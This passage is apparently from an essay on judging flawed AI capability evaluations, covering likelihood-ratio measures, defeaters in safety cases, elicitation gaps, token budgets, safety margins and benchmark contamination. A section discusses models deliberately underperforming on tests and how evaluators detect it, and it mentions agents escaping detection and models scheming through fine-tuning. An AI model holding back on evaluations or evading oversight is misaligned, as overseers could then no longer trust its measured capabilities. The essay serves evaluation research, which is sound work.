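The final probability depends on both the strength of the test and the evaluator's starting point, and a flaw reduces only the strength of the test. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several measures of the "weight" of a piece of evidence, some of which separate these two factors better than others. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) compares several of these measures.

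Keynes's measure is the logarithm of P(*C* | *E*)/P(*C*), the probability of the claim after the evidence divided by its probability before. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) also gives a measure due to Eells, which subtracts the earlier probability from the later one. Both measure how much the evidence changed the probability of the claim. A developer may be 97% sure that a model is safe after a test, but if it was 96% sure beforehand, little of that confidence came from the test.

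The drawback is that both measures depend on the starting point. If someone was already 90% sure of a claim, no evidence can raise the probability by more than 10 percentage points, however good the test. Good's measure, which comes from codebreaking in the Second World War, avoids this. It is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

log (P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*))

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio equals the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence changes the odds, and it doesn't depend on the prior. Estimating the ratio also makes people consider how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false, which they tend to skip.

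In base-10 logarithms, a failure on the sound test in the example has a weight of −0.99, and a failure with a possibly poor harness has a weight of −0.37, so the flaw removes 63% of the weight. The same flaw removes only 12% of the weight of a pass. The possible leak removes 59% of the weight of a pass and 8% of the weight of a failure. These percentages are the same whether someone's initial confidence was 10% or 50%.

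Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using more than one measure, because each draws on different judgements. For example, Keynes's measure can also be calculated from P(*E* | *C*)/P(*E*), and the result should be the same, so experts whose two answers disagree know that some of their estimates are inconsistent. For people who dislike giving numbers, they also offer a scale on which "confident" stands for 0.9, "neutral" for 0.5 and "surprised" for 0.1. An expert who moves from neutral to confident scores 0.26 on Keynes's measure, which they call "rather lukewarm". The same move scores 0.95 on Good's, so it makes no sense to use the same cut-off for both. There is no agreed cut-off for either measure. Barrett and colleagues point out that Bloomfield and Rushby do not say how much weight is enough, presumably because it depends on what could go wrong.

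### Three kinds of doubt

The flaws discussed so far have all been faults in the test. Safety engineers use the broader term "defeater" for any specific reason to doubt a claim, its evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types of defeater and apply them to an argument that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks.

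An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence. B4's refusals are an example, because the grader recorded failures on tasks the model had not attempted. Poor harnesses, leaked answers and faulty graders are usually undermining defeaters too, and they enter the calculation through *f*.

An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, even if the evidence is accurate. Zero Energy had no human defenders, so a critic can accept all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes and still doubt that the model could take over a company whose security staff are watching. The successes therefore have a likelihood ratio closer to 1 for the claim about real companies than for the claim about the simulation. Checking the transcripts won't fix this, because they only record attacks with no human defenders.

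A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows (a type of memory flaw) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With a better harness, from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Before Naptime, a critic could only suspect that the harness was too weak, which undermined the low score. Naptime's results proved that the model could do the task.

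Undermining and undercutting defeaters can at most return confidence in a claim to its level before the evaluation. A rebutting defeater can lower it further because it is itself evidence against the claim. If a flaw undermines a result, evaluators can often repair the test and run it again. An undercut inference needs a better proxy task, and a successfully rebutted claim needs to be withdrawn or narrowed.

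The labels are less clear-cut in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby use only two types and count faulty evidence as undercutting. The type can also depend on the claim in question. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, a developer has successfully tested its procedure for taking a dangerous model offline, and a critic produces evidence that staff would not follow the procedure under pressure. This evidence rebuts the assumption that the test was realistic but only undercuts the claim that the developer would take the model offline in time.

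How much a defeater matters also depends on what else supports the conclusion. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the open defeaters in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. One is that an AI system may use strategies no human would, so comparing it with human performance may understate the risk. The paper treats this as a structural problem for the argument that the system lacks the ability to do harm. It matters less for the case as a whole, which relies heavily on safeguards that should work even if the system has that ability. So even if two companies ran identical tests, the same defeater could invalidate one company's safety case but not the other's.

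### Whether a failure can put a ceiling on capability

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can establish only lower bounds on capability. Completing a task "conclusively establishes" that a model has the capability. When a model fails, evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they brought out its best performance. More training, a new harness or an undiscovered way of using the model might turn the failure into a success. A model might also have most of the skills a dangerous task requires and pick up the rest from material in its prompt. They conclude that failure alone is not strong evidence that the capability is absent.

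*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* supports part of this. It accepts that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, so there is no clear point at which evaluators have tried hard enough.

The asymmetry is real, but a pass is conclusive only if an incapable model could not have passed. This is nearly true when the model has to recover a secret that exists nowhere else, so a pass on such a task all but settles the matter, however poor the harness was. A pass does not settle it when answers may have leaked. In the worked example, a pass leaves the evaluator at least 90% sure that the model is capable only if the chance of a leak is about 3% or less. Evaluators therefore need an uncontaminated test to establish a lower bound on capability, as well as good elicitation to establish an upper bound.

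A failure is also evidence, as the fall from 30% to 16% shows. Whether it is enough depends on how sure the decision-maker needs to be. To bring the chance that the model is capable down to 10%, the evaluator in the example must put the chance that the harness was inadequate at no more than 19%. That is demanding, but a good team might manage it. To bring the chance that the model is capable down to 5%, the evaluator must put the chance of an inadequate harness at no more than 2.5%, and I doubt that many teams could defend that figure. The evaluator cannot bring the chance that the model is capable down to zero, and in that sense Barnett and Thiergart are plainly right.

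How far a flaw should move confidence also depends on whose use of the model the claim covers. If the claim is about misuse, evaluators need to find only the capabilities that people misusing the model could find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines good elicitation as effort comparable to that of a motivated bad actor. It also discusses asking evaluators to put in more effort than any attacker would, but describes this as probably too conservative. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle outdo attackers, especially if only evaluators can fine-tune the model or use versions without safety training. They think current evaluations fall short of this, and the advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

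If the concern is a system acting on its own, evaluators have no attacker's effort to match, and the system might use abilities that no human evaluator managed to bring out. A failed test is therefore much better evidence that this group of attackers could not do the task with this model this year than that the model cannot do it.

### Whether the numbers are invented

The obvious objection is that nobody measured the 30%, the 40% or the 90%. People who assess safety professionally tend to share this objection. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on safety cases or similar arguments for real systems. Thirteen had a negative opinion of methods that express confidence as a number, one had a positive opinion, two had no opinion and three gave unclear answers.

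The interviewees had good reasons to be wary of putting numbers on confidence. Some did not trust the methods, and some doubted that experts could turn what they know into reliable inputs. One asked whom to trust when two people put in very different numbers. Another imagined telling a regulator that he was 86% confident that a system would not hurt anyone, and then having to prove it. Some said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because engineers and managers are used to trusting numbers.

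The study is limited as evidence against the method. Diemert and colleagues recruited from their own professional networks, mostly people in fields such as cars, aviation and defence, and did not study frontier AI. Only two of the 19 participants had used a quantitative method on a real system. One was the person who liked it, and the other's opinion was unclear. So the 13 opponents were mostly judging methods they knew about but had not tried on real work.

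Besides the interviews, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a study by Graydon and Holloway that supports these doubts. It examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments, and every one gave implausible results when Graydon and Holloway changed the original authors' examples. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend two of their own earlier formulas for general use, because the formulas always produced low confidence in the final conclusion and took little account of what the argument was.

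Barrett and colleagues tried to make the inputs less dependent on personal judgment. They had 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts from 40 professions and estimate the chance that various doubts about a cyber safety case would hold up. The estimates were 68% for the doubt that aggregated scores miss real capabilities and 19% for the doubt that models scheme to get past fine-tuning. They varied by only a few percentage points over ten repetitions, so they are reproducible. But 50 instances of one model are likely to share the same mistakes, so the small variation is not evidence that 68% is right.

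The method can be useful even when its inputs are rough. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the probabilities in one of their own examples were "plucked from the air", and argue that the relationships among them matter more than the values. The example concerns software that has passed its tests, where the program that marks the tests may be faulty. They suppose that with a reliable marking program, correct software always passes and incorrect software passes 5% of the time, so correct software is 20 times as likely to pass. With a faulty one, correct software passes 50% of the time and incorrect software 30%, so correct software is only 1.7 times as likely to pass. Each of these numbers is debatable, but they would have to be very different to change the conclusion that the engineers should check the marking program before running more tests.

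The same is true of the failed cyber test. The table shows the chance that the model is capable despite failing, for three starting probabilities and several values of *f*.

| Chance that the harness was inadequate (*f*) | Starting at 10% | Starting at 30% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 20% | 3% | 10% | 21% |
| 40% | 5% | 16% | 30% |
| 60% | 6% | 20% | 37% |
| 100% | 9% | 28% | 48% |

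If we know only that the prior is between 10% and 50% and that *f* is between 20% and 60%, the probability that the model is capable is between 3% and 37%. If the company needs to be at least 90% sure that the model is incapable, this result can't settle the question. A sound test could have, since every figure in the top row is below 10%. Even rough guesses are therefore useful here, because they point to better elicitation as the next step.

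Comparisons are more reliable still. Whatever the prior, a poor harness weakens the evidence from a failure more than the evidence from a pass for every value of *f* in the table. The objection about two people with different numbers is also somewhat weaker, because people who disagree about the prior may well agree on the likelihood ratio, and each can apply it to their own prior.

Other conclusions are more sensitive to the assumed numbers. The 95% probability after a sound pass is based on incapable models passing 2% of the time. If they pass 5% of the time, it drops to 89%. I would not trust any final probability here to within a few percentage points. Barrett and colleagues likewise report that Bloomfield and Rushby intended the figures from their earlier method only for comparisons.

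*Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for recording doubts about safety arguments, warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. It recommends recording the reason for each doubt, the assumptions behind it and how much damage it could do, especially when someone dismisses it. For a flawed capability test, this means publishing the range used for *f*, and the evidence for that range, beside the final probability. A critic who thinks the harness was worse than the developer admits can then try a higher *f* and see whether the decision changes.

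The interviews also suggest that numbers should not replace the search for flaws. Twelve of the 19 practitioners had used defeaters and generally found them valuable. One had produced safety cases for several releases of a product before his organisation first searched systematically for reasons to doubt them. The search found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, and about 12 were hard to fix. Bayes' rule would not have found any of them, because people can assign an *f* only to flaws they have already thought of.

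## Weak elicitation: when the score may be too low

In the cyber example, the evaluator put the chance of an inadequate harness at 40%, and that figure largely determined how much evidence the model's failure provided. Evaluators can support such a figure by estimating the elicitation gap. The most direct way is to improve the elicitation and see how far the score rises. They can't try every improvement, so they must also judge how much further the untried ones could raise the score.

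### Sorting the failures that remain

Much of today's practice goes back to guidelines that METR published in March 2024. The aim is to find the score a model could reach with a moderate amount of further work, without making evaluators do all of that work. Evaluators start with basic elicitation, in which they fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it a command line, room to reason and a way to manage long tasks. They then study its failures on a set of practice tasks, fix what they can, and run the final test on separate tasks.

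METR sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them. A "spurious" failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task, for example when a model refuses or a bug cuts off its instructions. Evaluators should correct these failures even if they first appear in the final test. They can repair the fault and rerun the task, help the model past the obstacle and let it continue, or count the run as a success. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, for example when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Evaluators try to reduce real failures on the practice tasks but leave them uncorrected in the final test.

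METR also describes "tradeoffs", where a fix for one task may cause problems on others. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one told to hurry may become careless. Evaluators can either correct these failures in the final test or try to reduce them beforehand and not correct any that remain.

An evaluator can easily check how much spurious failures could matter by counting them as successes. If a model passes 40% of its runs and, like B4, refuses another 30%, its pass rate without the refusals would be between 40% and 70%. If even 70% is too low to be dangerous, the evaluator doesn't need to rerun anything.

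Evaluators can stop working on elicitation once they have fixed every spurious failure and either dealt with all other major types of failure or fixed the five most important and seen new types emerge. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. METR suggests checking this declaration later by having another team try to beat the score. It also lists warning signs. For example, a score that falls after researchers exclude or rerun some runs suggests that someone is gaming the test.

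METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the types of failure behave as it expected. The line between spurious and real failures also moves over time, because a failure with no obvious fix today may have one later. One of METR's examples of a real failure was difficulty compressing the history of a long task to fit the model's context window. By 2026, AISI researchers were using automatic summaries of earlier work as a simple technique for every model they tested.

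Developers now give outside evaluators access that makes it easier to remove some spurious failures. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's report. Capability tests are now only part of METR's work on risk. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also covers whether a developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm without being caught.

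AISI describes its own checklist in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Its researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix glaring failures, and try the prompting techniques that could plausibly help. They report negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues know what has already failed. AISI has since concentrated on the computing budget, a cause of low scores that is simpler to measure than prompt quality.

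### Larger budgets

Small token budgets used to make sense because older models often got stuck early, so extra tokens raised the cost without raising the score. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, reports that models released from November 2025 onwards could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

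In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in other fields by running six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks with budgets well above the usual ones. The table shows the average gain in score when the budget rose from the top of the usual range to the new limit.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
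|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two largest gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains in software were small because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 briefing that draws on the same work, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, even a budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference, so a shortage of tokens probably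 doesn't explain a low score there.

Evaluators can apply the same check to a single test by asking whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million has a slope of 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10. McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below 1 as weak growth. By that standard, all ten models they examined on AISI's cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so those scores are lower bounds.

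The slope also gives a rough estimate of the remaining gap. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. Two more doublings, to 200 million tokens, would raise the score to about 41%. The estimate is rough because the curve has to flatten at some point and nobody can yet reliably predict where. AISI is working on methods for forecasting the results of runs with large token budgets from runs with small ones.

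Small token budgets lower scores most on long tasks, because AISI found that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. No model completed The Last Ones, the 20-hour network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best current models can complete cyber tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours 80% of the time. With 50 million tokens, that length rises to about 14 hours, so an evaluator who used only the smaller budget would have underestimated it by a factor of about seven.

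AISI now tests frontier models at several token budgets. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra tokens still let a model solve new tasks. It has released an open-source tool, optstop, that saves money by continuing a test where the estimate is uncertain and stopping where it is stable.

A curve can flatten because the model has reached its limit, but McFadyen and colleagues point out that a cap on the number of turns, a timeout or poor handling of a long history can also flatten it. The transcripts usually show which of these happened.

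### More attempts

McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit up to 999 answers in a single run. This raised success rates over the first answer alone by a factor ranging from 1.11 on FrontierMath to 1.71 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it was not.

In these figures, a run counts as solved if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Whether that is fair depends on whether the model's user could recognize the correct answer. An intruder knows when a stolen password works, so a hundred wrong guesses may matter little. A novice following a model's advice in a laboratory may be unable to tell the correct answer from the wrong ones. Allowing unlimited attempts is therefore a reasonable way to elicit capability on many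 cyber tasks, but misleading for much technical advice.

The number of separate runs also matters. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of completing an attack on each attempt. It would have a 74% chance (0.97^10) of failing all ten attempts in an evaluation, and the evaluator might well report that it could not do the task. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.97^100) of succeeding at least once. Those attempts would cost around $1,000 at about $10 each, the average cost AISI reports for runs with a 50-million-token limit. This assumes the attacker can keep trying, which may not be true if the first failed attempt alerts the target.

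### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The foundation's benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize tested both at every level of reasoning effort.

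| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is nearly as large when both runs use maximum effort, where changing the harness adds 36 points. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, less than the roughly $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7%, so higher spending does not explain the gap. An evaluator who had only the Standard harness could have spent much more on reasoning and still missed most of the gain.

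Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A claim that a model can't do a task needs the second kind of test. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading, but many people did so when they compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness.

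A developer's own harness does not always help this much. METR (February 2026) tested whether its general-purpose harnesses were lowering models' scores on software tasks. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in a simple harness called ReAct with the same model in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 in METR's Triframe harness with the same model in OpenAI's Codex. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is no better than chance, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the result.

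The two findings are compatible. METR compared harnesses that already worked, whereas ARC Prize's Standard harness discarded reasoning that the model could otherwise have reused. Removing something a model relies on probably hurts its performance much more than a lack of polish does. But METR tested only two models, on tasks they had to complete without human input, and developers built Claude Code and Codex mainly for use with a person present. GPT-5 sometimes ended its runs in Codex by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

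METR also inspected tasks on which the developers' harnesses did much worse than its own, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. A second harness is therefore useful even when the average score stays the same, because large differences on individual tasks show where to look for faults.

### How wide a safety margin should be

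Since some gap always remains, developers have to decide how far below the dangerous level to set a test's alert. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it, so that evaluators can see when a model is approaching the critical level. The margin has to cover both the ability the test missed and the progress the model or its users may make before the next test.

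The best evidence for how large a margin should be is a record of how much scores on similar tasks have risen with better elicitation. AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance by the same amount as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold. If the skill being tested could improve that much, a margin of four times effective compute would be too narrow, even before allowing for progress between tests.

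Developers do not always provide such evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on whether they show that their elicitation efforts match those of likely attackers. One framework, which scored 50%, named suitable methods, including fine-tuning and tool use, but gave no evidence that they were enough and did not connect them to what an attacker might do.

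Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a formal model of how far tests lag behind a model's true ability. They place danger on a single scale and take as their estimate the highest level at which any test detects the ability. Each level has a detection rate *r*, which is higher where testing is more thorough. The probability that the estimate is no higher than *x*, when the true level is *y*, is:

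P(estimate ≤ *x*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *x* to *y*

If the detection rate is a constant *k*, the probability that the estimate falls short by more than *m* is e^(−*km*). The average shortfall approaches 1/*k*, so doubling the detection rate halves the average shortfall.

Bova and colleagues set the danger threshold at 5 on a scale of 0 to 10 and ask how likely tests are to miss the crossing of that threshold by the time models reach 10. In a scenario that corresponds to a detection rate of 0.5, the chance is e^(−2.5), or 8%. If evaluators have few tests above level 6, so that the rate there falls to 0.1, the chance rises to about 40%. It exceeds 80% if the threshold lies in the region with few tests. Developers often face this last case because tests of the most dangerous skills are the hardest to build.

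The same formula shows how wide a margin should be. If a developer sets its alert a distance *m* below the dangerous level, the probability that the alert has not gone off by the time a model reaches that level is e^(−*km*). A margin equal to the average shortfall makes this probability e^(−1), or 37%. Reducing it to 5% requires a margin three times the average shortfall.

Real margins probably need to be even wider. Bova and colleagues chose their detection rates for illustration, and they assume that tests never give false alarms. The formula also assumes that detection at one level is independent of detection at another. Weak elicitation violates that assumption, because one bad harness can make a model fail every test at once. If there is a 10% chance of such a fault, the chance that every test misses the ability is at least 10%, however wide the margin. A margin can compensate for a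 score that is somewhat too low, but not for a test that could not have detected the ability at all.

### Testers and the people they stand in for

Another way to support an inability claim is to argue that the testers tried harder than any attacker would. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers such terrorists, and its members are probably more skilled. If someone publishes a better harness, both groups can use it, so the team keeps its advantage. If this team cannot get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably cannot either.

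This argument is attractive because people can check it. Nobody knows the full extent of a model's abilities, but a developer can document how many people tested it, how skilled they were, how long they worked and what they spent.

The comparison has to include money as well as skill. In a study of two simulated networks, AISI found that increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. An unskilled attacker with a large budget might therefore outdo a team of experts with a small budget. A test with 10 million tokens per run could support a claim about the unskilled attacker only if the testers had evidence that more tokens would not help.

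The argument also weakens over time. Redwood Research limits it to a fixed deployment, in which neither the model nor its surroundings change. Once better methods appear, the developer has to repeat the tests. Retesting works as long as the developer keeps control of the model and can restrict it if the new results are worse.

If a model's weights become public, the testers need to have elicited as much capability as anyone who might later work on the model. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could match the whole machine learning research community. Very wide release raises a milder version of this problem. METR notes that many users may try many different approaches, and only one of them has to find something the testers missed.

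### A model that holds back

The problems described so far come from the testers' limited knowledge or resources. A model that deliberately underperforms would score too low even if the testers were better than any attacker at eliciting its capabilities. If a capable model were certain to underperform, a failed test would be no evidence that the model lacks the capability.

Deliberate underperformance would also undermine the usual checks. A score that stays flat as the budget grows normally suggests that the model lacks the ability, but a model that was holding back could produce the same result. More attempts would not help either, because the failures would all have the same cause. A claim that a highly capable model cannot do a task therefore needs separate evidence that the model was trying.

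Redwood Research says underperformance is less likely if the model can't work out that failing would serve its purposes, if its results fit the trend of earlier models, or if it does better on easier tasks than on harder ones. The opposite observations make underperformance more likely, especially a sudden drop on dangerous tasks in a model that does well on similar harmless ones.

None of these observations is conclusive. The author judged that models at the time could not underperform in a targeted way, but that judgement is less reliable now that models more often distinguish tests from real use. Some abilities improve in jumps, so a departure from the trend may mean nothing. For unusual skills, nobody knows what a normal pattern would look like.

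Fine-tuning on the task gives stronger evidence if the training rewards good performance and the graders can recognise it. Redwood Research expects a model to need only a few examples to stop holding back, much as it needs only a few to stop refusing. If the score jumps after a little training, the model probably had the ability already. If the score stays low after training on closely similar tasks, the model is less likely to be holding back, though evaluators could still miss a model that does so only on the final test.

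Evaluators can also test their methods on a model with a known hidden ability. They train the model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, then run the whole evaluation without the password to see whether their elicitation recovers the full score. METR suggested this check in 2024 but did not require it. A method that fails the check cannot support a claim that a model lacks an ability. Passing is weaker evidence, because a model that learned to underperform on its own might respond differently to training, and because the check covers only abilities that the developers already know how to bring out.

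### When a weak test is enough

A failure under weak elicitation can still support the claim that a model lacks a capability, if the model fell far enough short. Suppose that, with a small budget, a model can reliably complete cyber tasks that take a person 10 minutes, while the dangerous attack would take a person 20 hours, or 120 times as long. The larger budget in AISI's estimate raised task length by a factor of seven, so a similar improvement would bring this model to little more than an hour. An attacker who needs only one success in many attempts could manage longer tasks, but they would still be much shorter than 20 hours. If the model had started at 3 hours, its failure would be weak evidence of inability, because the same sevenfold improvement could bring it to 21 hours.

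The transcripts must also show that the model attempted the task and failed because it lacked the ability. If it fails the dangerous task but solves easier tasks of the same kind in the same harness, then at least its tools work. The evidence that it lacks the ability is stronger if the evaluators helped it past one obstacle, as METR's procedure allows, and it still could not finish.

Evaluators should have measured some of the gap between the score and what the model can do. If the score doesn't change with ten times the budget, many more attempts or a second harness, the chance that the original harness was inadequate may well be below the 19% that the evaluator in the cyber example needed. If the model is capable of holding back, evaluators should also have checked that fine-tuning doesn't raise the score.

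The claim must also stay narrow. It should name the model version, the people it covers and the period for which it holds. It also depends on the weights staying secure.

If these conditions are not met, evaluators can still report that a specific model failed with a specific harness, budget and number of attempts.

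## Contamination: when the model may have seen the answers

Contamination of the training data usually raises scores, unlike weak elicitation, which lowers them. In the worked example, the probability that a passing model was capable fell from 95% to 67% after allowing for a 25% chance that the answers had leaked. Evaluators can rarely prove whether a leak happened, but they can often refine that 25% estimate, or estimate what the score would be without the leaked items.

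### How test material gets into training data

Developers train language models on much of the public web, where many sites carry copies of test questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas et al., 2026) describes how new benchmarks quickly spread through code repositories, discussion forums and datasets built from other datasets. Even a benchmark with restricted access can leak indirectly, for example if a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an older one that saw the questions.

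Evaluators also leak test data. *TRUCE* (2024), which proposes keeping benchmarks private, cites a review in which 42% of the evaluation papers examined may have exposed test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers had submitted the questions through services that did not rule out using them for training. The exposed data came to 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks.

A paraphrase of a question and its answer can help a model as much as an exact copy. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a fairly small 13-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-4. The effect of a discussion of a solution is harder to predict, because it may contain the answer or only a hint.

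Keeping a test private prevents its questions from leaking, but Angulo and colleagues point out that a model may still have trained on the material behind them. Suppose researchers write a secret test of clinical genetics from published case reports. A model that trained on those reports can recall which gene caused which disease without having seen the test. A prediction question has a similar weakness if the outcome became public before the model's training ended.

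The size of the effect varies widely. The 13-billion-parameter model was deliberately trained on the reworded items, whereas most leaks are a few stray copies in a vast amount of text. Gallus (2025), in *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs*, studied accidental leaks of mathematics problems and found only modest gains, at particular levels of difficulty. He thinks leaks are unlikely to explain most of the recent progress in mathematics. A test's presence online is therefore a reason to check the score, but not enough to discard it.

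### Ways to detect a leak

The available methods differ in how much access to the model they need and in which leaks they can find.

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap search | The training data | Misses paraphrases and translations |
| Completing masked items | The model's written answers | Misses leaks that the model cannot or will not recite |
| Freshly written parallel questions | Authors who can match the original difficulty | A lower score may mean that the new questions are harder |
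| Comparing items by date | Dated items and a reliable training cut-off | Difficulty may have changed over time |
| Perturbing questions | Changes that leave the tested skill intact | A lower score may reflect fragile reasoning |
| Statistical tests of confidence | The probabilities the model gives to words, and often comparable unseen text | Misses small leaks and can mistake a difference in style for a leak |

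In an overlap search, a developer looks for long runs of words that appear in both the test and the training data. Outsiders can seldom do this, because most developers do not publish their training data. To catch paraphrases, a developer can have a second language model look for passages with the same meaning, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that this is expensive and only as good as the second model. A search also goes out of date, because the next crawl of the web may pick up the test.

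Masking can test for contamination without access to the training data. The evaluator hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. Someone who knows the subject can work out the right answer but has little chance of guessing the exact wording of a wrong one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes a study in which some commercial models supplied the hidden option. Success is good evidence that the model saw the question, but failure is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

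Evaluators can measure the effect of a leak more directly by writing new questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues report that a Mistral model's accuracy fell by 13% on new questions that mirrored the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. To check that the new questions are not harder, evaluators can give both sets to people, or to a model that cannot have seen either.

A version that needs fewer resources compares a model's confidence on each original question with its confidence on a reworded one. *PaCoST* (2024) applied this test to six popular benchmarks and found signs of contamination in each for at least one model. That does not prove that all six leaked, since testing many models on many benchmarks will produce some false alarms.

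Some evaluators look for a drop in score on questions written after the model's training ended. Outsiders usually have to rely on the developer for that date. A new question may also follow a familiar template, which the model can complete without the reasoning the question is meant to test.

Changing the test questions can expose contamination. Angulo and colleagues cite work in which models that did well on new word problems often failed after researchers changed the names or numbers or added an irrelevant clause. They advise evaluators to choose the changes before scoring and to report the scores on both the original and changed questions, with their uncertainty. They treat a drop larger than chance would produce as evidence of contamination, but not proof.

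Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, looked for the opposite pattern, in which models do better on a corrupted question. They had copies of a model delete parts of a question, reword it and add noise, then gave the combined results to another copy to answer. This should make the question harder, but several models did better than when they received a single faithful version. Song and colleagues suspect that the fragments triggered memories of the original. But the combined results could include several versions of the question, so some of the gain may have come from having more than one version to work from.

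### What it means to find no leak

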